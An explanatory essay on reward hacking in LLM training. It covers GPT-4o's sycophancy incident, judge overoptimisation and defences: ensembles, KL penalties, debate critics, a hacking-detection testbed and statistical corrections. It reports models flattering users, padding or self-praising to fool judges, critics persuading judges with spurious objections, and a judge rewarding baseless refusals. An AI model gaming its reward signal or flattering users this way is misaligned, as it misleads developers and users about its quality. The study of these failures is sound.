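As a judge, GPT-4.1 came close to the human ratings, giving its five highest scores to the five systems that people rated highest, though one of the five was GPT-4.1 itself. The other four evaluators each gave their top score to a system that people scored below 4 out of 100. Averaging all five evaluators with equal weight meant that GPT-4.1's scores could not offset the errors of the other four.

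That doesn't make GPT-4.1 the better judge in general. In Czech it scored its own translations slightly above Shy-hunyuan-MT's, and people disagreed.

Training against metrics doesn't fully explain the wrong kind of Arabic, because some systems that the organisers tested unmodified also scored near zero. But tuning may have made it more common. The competition included Command A twice, once unmodified and once as CommandA-WMT, with preference tuning and the MBR decoding that Fernandes and colleagues had tested. In all eight language pairs where people rated both, the automatic ranking put the tuned version higher. Human raters also preferred it in six of them, including Czech, where the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. In Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6.

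Command A is large, at 111 billion parameters, and was also one of the ranking's judges, but the comparison is still useful because both entries share a base model. The automatic ranking correctly showed the direction of the change in most languages but was badly wrong in one, and the average does not distinguish that language from the others.

The WMT organisers also used the automatic scores to choose which systems people rated. They had money to rate about 18 systems per language pair. They first took the eight small open models with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places with the next best systems of any size. For the systems left out, the automatic ranking became the official result. A small model whose automatic scores were too low could therefore be left out, with no human ratings to correct its rank.

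The correlation between annotators who scored the same passages was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, so the large gap in Arabic is much easier to trust than small differences in rank in other languages.

Rankings that rely entirely on LLM judges have been vulnerable to much cruder manipulation. In 2024, researchers got high win rates on several of them by submitting fixed answers regardless of the question, which any human reader would have noticed.

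### When the misleading signal came from users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fed their anger and doubts. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

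In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

That can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, and training begins to encourage it.

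The thumbs-up ratings came from people who did like the answers, at least when they pressed the button, so this wasn't a case of a model misjudging what users liked. But a person who presses thumbs-up is rating a reply to their own message, often about their own plans or feelings, and hasn't yet lived with the advice. A stranger comparing two unlabelled answers might well have liked them less. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

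Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company had trained and evaluated the model partly on the same kind of user feedback.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave good metrics more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the model, which it now calls the wrong decision. It has since said it will let such concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good.

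This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include the weights, the test results or a version of the model trained without the new reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. The case is good evidence that a worse model can still get favourable user feedback, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward made the model worse.

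### The goblins

In 2026, OpenAI reported that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to training for "Nerdy", an optional personality. One of the reward signals scored answers with creature words higher than otherwise similar answers without them, as Gizmodo reports in *The goblins came back to haunt us*. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

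The other third of the mentions came from responses that didn't use the Nerdy personality, which is more worrying for anyone training a model. OpenAI explains that once training rewards a stylistic habit, later training can spread it, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as finetuning examples or preference data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

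## Safeguards applied to the judge and the training run

Choosing a good reward model before training begins takes fewer resources than any other safeguard. Until 2024, developers had no public benchmark for reward models and mostly evaluated them by testing the policies trained against them.

### Choosing from a benchmark

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a test for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of which people have verified as better. A reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the better answer scores higher, so random guessing would get about 50% right. The prompts cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning.

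ArmoRM ranked first among more than 80 models tested, with an overall score of 89.0. It scored 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on the harder chat section, which includes pairs from LLMBar. Yet in the human vote run by Frick and colleagues, the policy trained on ArmoRM's choices gained only 11 points, which could be due to chance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy had a weak positive relationship with the quality of the resulting policy, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

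Later benchmarks are harder. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a judge detects small errors and ignores differences in style. Judges that scored higher on it were also better at picking answers to mathematics and coding problems from a 13-billion-parameter model's samples. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also predicts best-of-n results well, though it concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning. It advises developers to use the top model's training recipe to build a judge for their own setup, instead of downloading the top model itself.

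It makes sense that benchmarks predict best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, which produces new kinds of answers that a benchmark made beforehand can't include.

### A test designed around overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark that would predict how badly a judge gets overoptimised. They studied 14 public reward models on mathematics, using the answer key as the truth. Each reward model picked the best of up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. The team fitted Gao's best-of-n formula to the results and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

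γ = area between the judge's curve and the true curve / area under the true curve

If the area under the true curve is 10 and the area between the curves is 3, γ is 0.3. A judge that tracks the truth perfectly has a γ of 0. The measure was also closely related to how well policies did after training with PPO, with an r² above 0.7. (r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another explains.)

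Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 answers per judge, so the team tried 16 designs for a much smaller test. The table shows how well six of those designs predicted γ for two policies.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ, Mistral-7B policy | r² with γ, Llama-3-8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
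| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row shows RewardBench's method of testing mathematics, which predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a judge could often tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Using right answers in the same step-by-step style as the wrong ones removed much of that clue, and drawing the wrong answers from many models helped even more.

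In the last design, a judge gets credit only if it scores all three right answers higher than all three wrong ones. Random scoring would achieve this one time in 20, compared with one time in two for a single pair, so luck affects the result less.

The designs that predicted γ best didn't predict PPO results best. One had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law in benchmark design. With so few judges, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.03 and 0.94 is far too large for that.

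The same approach predicted best-of-n results for code better than the two older benchmarks did. For safety, the r² wasn't statistically significant. The mathematics results depend on an answer key, so a judge that does well on such a test could still overrate a confident tone in ordinary chat.

### Judges go out of date

A judge finetuned on answers from older models may be worse at judging answers from newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with an older group of models that solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems and a newer group that solved 42 to 50%. They finetuned three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three training methods for each. The judges had to pick the right answer from pairs that contained one right and one wrong answer by the same model.

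All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on the older ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge. Training on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points and lowered accuracy on the older ones by at most 3.3 points.

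A developer can sometimes update an old judge instead of training a new one. In a further test, the team took the three judges trained with DPO on older answers and continued their training on newer ones. Two of the updated judges came within a point of judges trained from scratch on the newer answers. The third closed about half of a 7-point gap.

Judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same models. This suggests training a judge on the prompts that will be used to train the policy.

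The newer models in this experiment were never trained against the judges. A policy trained against a judge can shift towards outputs that the judge overrates, so these drops probably understate how quickly a judge goes out of date during reinforcement learning.

The most direct remedy is to keep retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit but did not test that estimate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts during training to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy uses to produce text. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Hidden states differed clearly between eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones, but 16 answers are too few to show that the approach would work generally.

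Retraining also needs new labels, and if a larger LLM supplies them, the updated judge can inherit that LLM's blind spots. Retraining on labels from Liu's gold judge, for example, would have made the updated judge reward the baseless refusals even more.

### Stopping sooner

A KL penalty makes it costly for the policy to move away from the starting model. With PPO, the reward for an answer becomes

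reward = judge's score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Suppose an answer that exploits a blind spot in the reward model scores 1.5 points more than an honest one, and training has made it about 22,000 times more likely. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 10β. With β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.1, which leaves most of the 1.5-point advantage. With β = 0.2 it is 2.0, which more than cancels the advantage. But the same penalty would apply to a genuinely better answer whose probability had risen by the same factor, so a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also prevent improvement.

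In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) saw this trade-off with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the gold judge. With one training judge, they needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, but the policy ended up with a much lower gold score than it could have reached. In Liu's experiment, the gold score fell at all four penalty weights tried.

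Early stopping is simpler. The developer saves checkpoints and keeps one from before quality began to fall. That checkpoint is hard to identify because the training judge's score usually keeps rising after true quality has peaked.

Stopping training after a fixed number of steps isn't a safe rule either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against judges with different planted biases. Where hacking occurred, it began between step 68 and step 478.

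The developer therefore needs a second signal. Another judge can provide one if its errors differ from the training judge's. Human ratings are safer but take a lot of work. Detecting a true 55% win rate takes about 780 votes, so comparing ten checkpoints with the starting model would take about 7,800 votes, or 950 hours at the pace of Feng's raters. Rating only three checkpoints would take about 2,340 votes and should still reveal a large decline, though it wouldn't locate the peak precisely.

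### Several reward models at once

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that an answer that fools one won't fool the others. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

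Suppose an answer gets scores of 1, 1 and 7 because one model wrongly rates it highly. The mean is 3 and the differences from the mean are −2, −2 and 4, so the variance is (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8. With λ = 0.5, the value the team used in its main best-of-n results, the variance-penalised score is 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. The table compares this answer with two others.

| Invented answer | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
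|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1.0, 1.0, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 6.0, 7.0, 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Averaging would favour the second answer over the good one. The two cautious methods would favour the good one, but all three would choose the answer that fools every model.

Each ensemble in the experiment had five reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters each. The gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. To imitate disagreement between human raters, the researchers also ran a version in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

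In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall with the worst-case or variance-penalised methods, but it did fall with averaging when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives the figure as up to 70%). These percentages are less informative than the absence of a fall, because a reward score has no natural zero and the percentages therefore depend on the scale.

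With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. Ensembles still helped when each reward model was about as large as the policy. Training an ensemble takes fairly little computation because every member starts from the same pretrained model, but scoring takes five times as much as with a single reward model.

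The main objection to the ensemble is that its members are too alike. They shared a pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. If the data never showed that an invented citation makes an answer worse, all five models may overrate answers that contain one. Eisenstein and others conclude in the title of a later paper (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

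Using models from different companies may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors, as Zhou's panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges showed.

### Training the judge to resist tricks

A developer can also try to correct a single judge's scoring errors. One way is to train it on reworded versions of the same answer, so that wording alone doesn't change the score. Another is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for bad answers that the judge overrates and adds them to its training data with the correct label.

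Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested reward models on transformed inputs and trained more robust versions. When they used the robust versions to align language models, the outputs won, in the best case, 59% of comparisons against outputs from models aligned with a standard reward model.

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies against robust reward models with 8 billion parameters, using RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, answers became 40% shorter while the win rate rose by 7%, which makes the gain harder to attribute to padding. AlpacaEval's evaluator is an LLM, so the policies may still have learned some other feature that LLM judges score highly.

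Patching a judge against known tricks leaves it open to unknown ones, as Lyu and colleagues found with their judges. A robust judge would need to handle whole classes of tricks, including ones that nobody thought to put in its training data.

### Adding an opponent

In debate training, a second player points out flaws in the policy's answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an LLM judge supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the fixed judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

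The same model solved the problem as "Alice" and then, as "Bob", wrote a critique of Alice's solution. The judge read the solution and the critique and decided, eight separate times, whether Alice's final answer was correct. The rewards were based on these verdicts and did not depend on the answer key. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

The team evaluated the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If 75% of the policy's answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 75% accurate without distinguishing good answers from bad.

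Without Bob, the judge's coefficient fell steadily during training, and the judge gave the policy higher rewards while the policy's accuracy on held-out problems declined. With Bob, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the policy kept its accuracy over many more steps.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
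| Answer key | 77.3% |

The paper's figure of 45% for "performance gap recovered" comes from these peaks:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Training with the answer key shows how much the policy could gain from a judge that was always right. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key, or only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

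Part of that persistence may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so after the same number of steps the debate policy had probably changed less than the policy trained with the judge alone. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too.

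Bob can also hack the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped Bob from explaining complicated errors properly. The team thinks critics will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them. It also cites a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

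A weaker judge was hacked sooner, though letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for this. Someone training a small model may face a different problem, because the judge is usually much stronger than the policy. Elasky and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. A small model playing Bob may therefore be of little help to a large judge.

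### Detecting hacking from the training log

If prevention fails, a developer can look for signs of hacking in the answers and stop the run. Testing a detector is difficult because nobody knows exactly when hacking begins in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they plant a known bias in the judge:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score came from an LLM judge with a rubric. The bonus was 1 if the answer contained a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The team used GRPO and a 27-billion-parameter judge to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to hacking.

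The onset is the first step at which the average gap between the training score and the clean score exceeds a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring answers contain the feature. A gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earn the bonus. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often, with the earliest and latest steps as a range. The range for the fixed layout was wide, from step 301 to step 443, because the policy adopted the layout gradually.

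Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner. The team compared the odds of finding each feature in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and took more than 450 steps to spread. Features with ratios between 0.86 and 1.09 spread between steps 68 and 301. This order fits Lyu's result that policies first exploit tricks they already produce fairly often.

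A standard benchmark judged by an LLM could fail to show the damage. On the general instructions, the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on the strict version of IFBench, an instruction-following test, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5.

The detector is an LLM agent that can read the training log, run statistical checks and compare answers from different steps. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. The table shows the distance between each detector's estimate and the reference onset, summed over the six runs.

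| Detector | Total error, steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Purpose-built agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 3 |

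The best agent was off by 20 steps on average, and 82 of its 120 total steps of error came from the gradual layout run. The fixed monitors checked 16 evenly spaced steps, one at a time, and missed half the runs even when they were given the scores. A single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, so a detector can find the problem only by comparing early answers with late ones, nearly all of which end that way.

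The agent had the complete log, including answers from long after hacking began. A developer monitoring a live run doesn't have those later answers, so the same agent might raise the alarm much later than its 20-step error suggests. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would stop a healthy run. Most of the planted features were easy to describe and count, whereas a policy that gradually became more persuasive about false claims would leave a less obvious trace.

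### Which safeguards human raters have tested

Of the safeguards, choosing a better judge has the most direct human evidence, which comes from Chatbot Arena votes on Frick's nine policies. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* reports an average of only 190 votes per pair of models, for a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The pooled scores can separate the best judges from the worst, but the votes on a single pair of models usually can't separate two similar judges.

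Early stopping also has some support, because Stiennon's raters liked heavily optimised summaries less. But those ratings came after training and didn't test an automatic rule for when to stop.

Fernandes's is the closest test of ensembles that used human judgments. In it, a weighted combination of translation metrics did better than a single metric. But the metrics were different and were used only to choose among existing translations, so the result doesn't show that five nearly identical reward models would protect a chatbot during reinforcement learning.

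Researchers tested the other safeguards mainly against other models or answer keys. Coste et al. tested ensembles and KL penalties against a gold reward model, and Kenton et al. tested debates against known answers to mathematics questions. CHERRL's clean score came from an LLM judge. Five CHERRL authors also labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. They agreed closely, but they were judging whether the planted feature was visible, not whether the answer was good.

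A first human test of ensembles would need only about 780 votes, enough for a single comparison. Someone could train one policy against a single reward model and another against an ensemble, then ask people to compare their answers without telling them which policy wrote which.

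## Safeguards applied to the measurement

A developer who can't stop a policy from exploiting its judge can still try to report the true gain, usually by training against one judge and measuring with another.

### Measuring with a different judge

Evaluating a model with a different judge from the one used in training works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, examined that assumption in machine translation, where developers often use automatic metrics both to build systems and to evaluate them. They call the problem metric interference, which occurs when a metric influences a system's output and the same metric or a related one then scores that output.

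They began with a mild case, using metrics only to choose the training data. They finetuned copies of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy learned from a random sample, and each of the others from the examples that a different metric scored highest. The table shows how the same three metrics scored the copies' translations from English into Chinese.

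| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | **73.0** | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | **74.8** | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | **2.44** |

The model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric, so these scores can't show which filter is best. The improvement over random sampling is easier to believe because it appears in BLEU, an older metric that only compares wording with a reference translation. With CometKiwi's selection, for example, BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2.

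Interference was stronger when a metric chose among finished translations. The translation model Tower-v2-7B generated 20 candidates for each sentence, and MBR decoding picked the one that COMET rated most similar to the rest. Compared with ordinary decoding, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF, which compares strings of characters with a reference, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also showed an improvement, but BLEURT, another trained metric, fell slightly.

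The distortion is clearer in the scores of individual sentences. When the team replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When the team used COMET to choose the translations, that share was about 63%, and in most of the remaining cases COMET rose while chrF fell.

COMET's scores also shifted relative to chrF when BLEURT was used for selection, even though nothing had been optimised for COMET. The shift was smaller, but a developer using COMET as the held-out evaluator would still have overestimated the result. Pombal and colleagues think trained metrics share biases because they have similar training data and architectures. A metric like chrF could err in the other direction by giving good translations low scores when their wording differs from the reference. However, the team found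 the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

LLM judges also overrated outputs they had selected themselves. When Prometheus 2, a judge with 7 billion parameters, chose the translations, its average grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell by 0.8 points. A judge from an unrelated model family is a better choice for evaluation, though some of those also overrated the outputs of Zhou's policy.

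### Correcting a score with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It learns to predict the suspect metric's score from the scores of several other metrics, using translations that the suspect metric did not influence. It then replaces the suspect scores with its predictions. Suppose translations that COMET did not influence usually have a COMET score of 86 when they have a certain combination of chrF and MetricX scores. If a translation chosen using COMET has the same combination but a COMET score of 89, MINTADJUST would replace the 89 with about 86.

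The team tested the method on 11 language pairs from the 2024 WMT competition. One entry had used COMET to choose its translations and ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. For each pair of systems that included this entry, the team measured how closely a metric's ranking of the two systems, and the level of confidence in that ranking, matched those from human ratings, with 1 as a perfect match.

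| Evaluator | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET with MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST made almost no difference overall and helped slightly among strong systems. More surprisingly, switching to xCOMET or MetricX was no better than staying with COMET, even though COMET had chosen the translations. One version of MINTADJUST scored 0.866 on all systems, but it was the best of 18 versions tried on the same data, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

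The correction can't remove an error that all the metrics share. The team didn't test it on a model trained to score higher on a metric, and left that to future work.

### Adjusting for length

If a developer knows about a particular bias, statistics can remove much of its effect. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's, and it tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

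P(model wins) = sigmoid(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the differences) + instruction term)

The model term represents how strongly the judge favors the model's answers apart from their length, and the instruction term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the baseline. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so lengthening an already long answer has little further effect. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the formula's predictions over all the instructions.

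Suppose φ is 1 and the other two terms are zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the formula predicts a 68% win rate. Without the length term, it predicts 50%, so the whole advantage comes from length.

The adjustment made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking of 38 models also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

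Some of the models that lost most from the adjustment had been trained against a judge. One was a Mistral model trained with DPO using a reward model called PairRM, then combined with best-of-16 sampling. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's. The adjustment lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0% and its rank by eight places.

A developer can also game the adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left only its best ones intact. The formula attributed the losses to length, so the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

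The method also needs both long and short answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If training has made nearly all of a policy's answers longer than the baseline's, the formula has to extrapolate how the judge would rate shorter ones.

The same approach can handle other biases, such as a preference for lists, but only if someone first suspects the bias and adds a term for it. A correction for style, for example, didn't reveal that Liu's policy misrepresented what users had asked for.

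### Adding a small human sample

Human ratings can correct a judge's errors even if nobody knows what causes them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here, the judge scores all the answers and people rate a random sample of them:

estimate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human rating − judge's score) on the rated answers

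In this invented example, a judge scores a model's answers from 0 to 10 before and after training:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean on all answers | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of (human − judge) on rated answers | −0.2 | −1.6 | |
| Corrected estimate | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

The judge overrated the untrained model by 0.2 points and the trained one by 1.6, so nearly all of the apparent gain was false. The developer can detect this without knowing which kind of answer misled the judge.

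People have to rate answers from both the untrained and the trained model, because training a model changes the judge's error on its answers. If people had rated only the untrained model's answers, the developer would have subtracted 0.2 from both models' mean scores and still reported a gain of 1.5.

The answers that people rate must be a random sample. If the judge overrates long answers and people rate only short ones to save time, a correction based on their ratings won't remove that error. As in any human test, the raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer.

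For each model, the 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of (human − judge) / number of rated answers + variance of judge's scores / number of judged answers)

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers from each model and people rate 100 of them. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for both sets of scores and 1.0 for the differences between human and judge, the corrected gain is 0.1 ± 0.29. The human ratings alone would give an interval of ± 0.42, so adding the judge's scores narrows the interval about as much as doubling the number of human ratings would. With only 30 ratings per model, the interval would be about ± 0.5. That can't establish a gain of 0.1, but it easily rules out the gain of 1.5 shown by the judge's scores alone.

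A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict human ratings poorly. With very few human ratings, PPI++ can't set this weight reliably, and Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that it can then do worse than using the human ratings alone.

### Reusing an old correction

Developers would save a lot of work if they could measure a judge's errors once and apply the same correction to every new model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction for yes-or-no verdicts that makes this possible under certain conditions:

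accuracy = (acceptance − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The correction rearranges the earlier formula for how often a judge accepts answers. People need to label enough answers to measure the judge's two rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. They show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled and test sets, as long as the judge's two rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when that share differs.

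Training against a judge can change those rates, as it did in Zhou's experiment. With the rates from before training, the formula gives an accuracy of 92% for the trained policy, but its true accuracy was still about 20%.

Rates can also differ between models that nobody trained against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

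| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing a correction made the error worse, and the interval was still narrow enough to look convincing. Separate labels gave the right direction but overestimated the lead, and the interval just missed the true value. The judge was very poor at this task. The difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler advises reporting this difference for each model and making weaker claims when it is small or varies between models.

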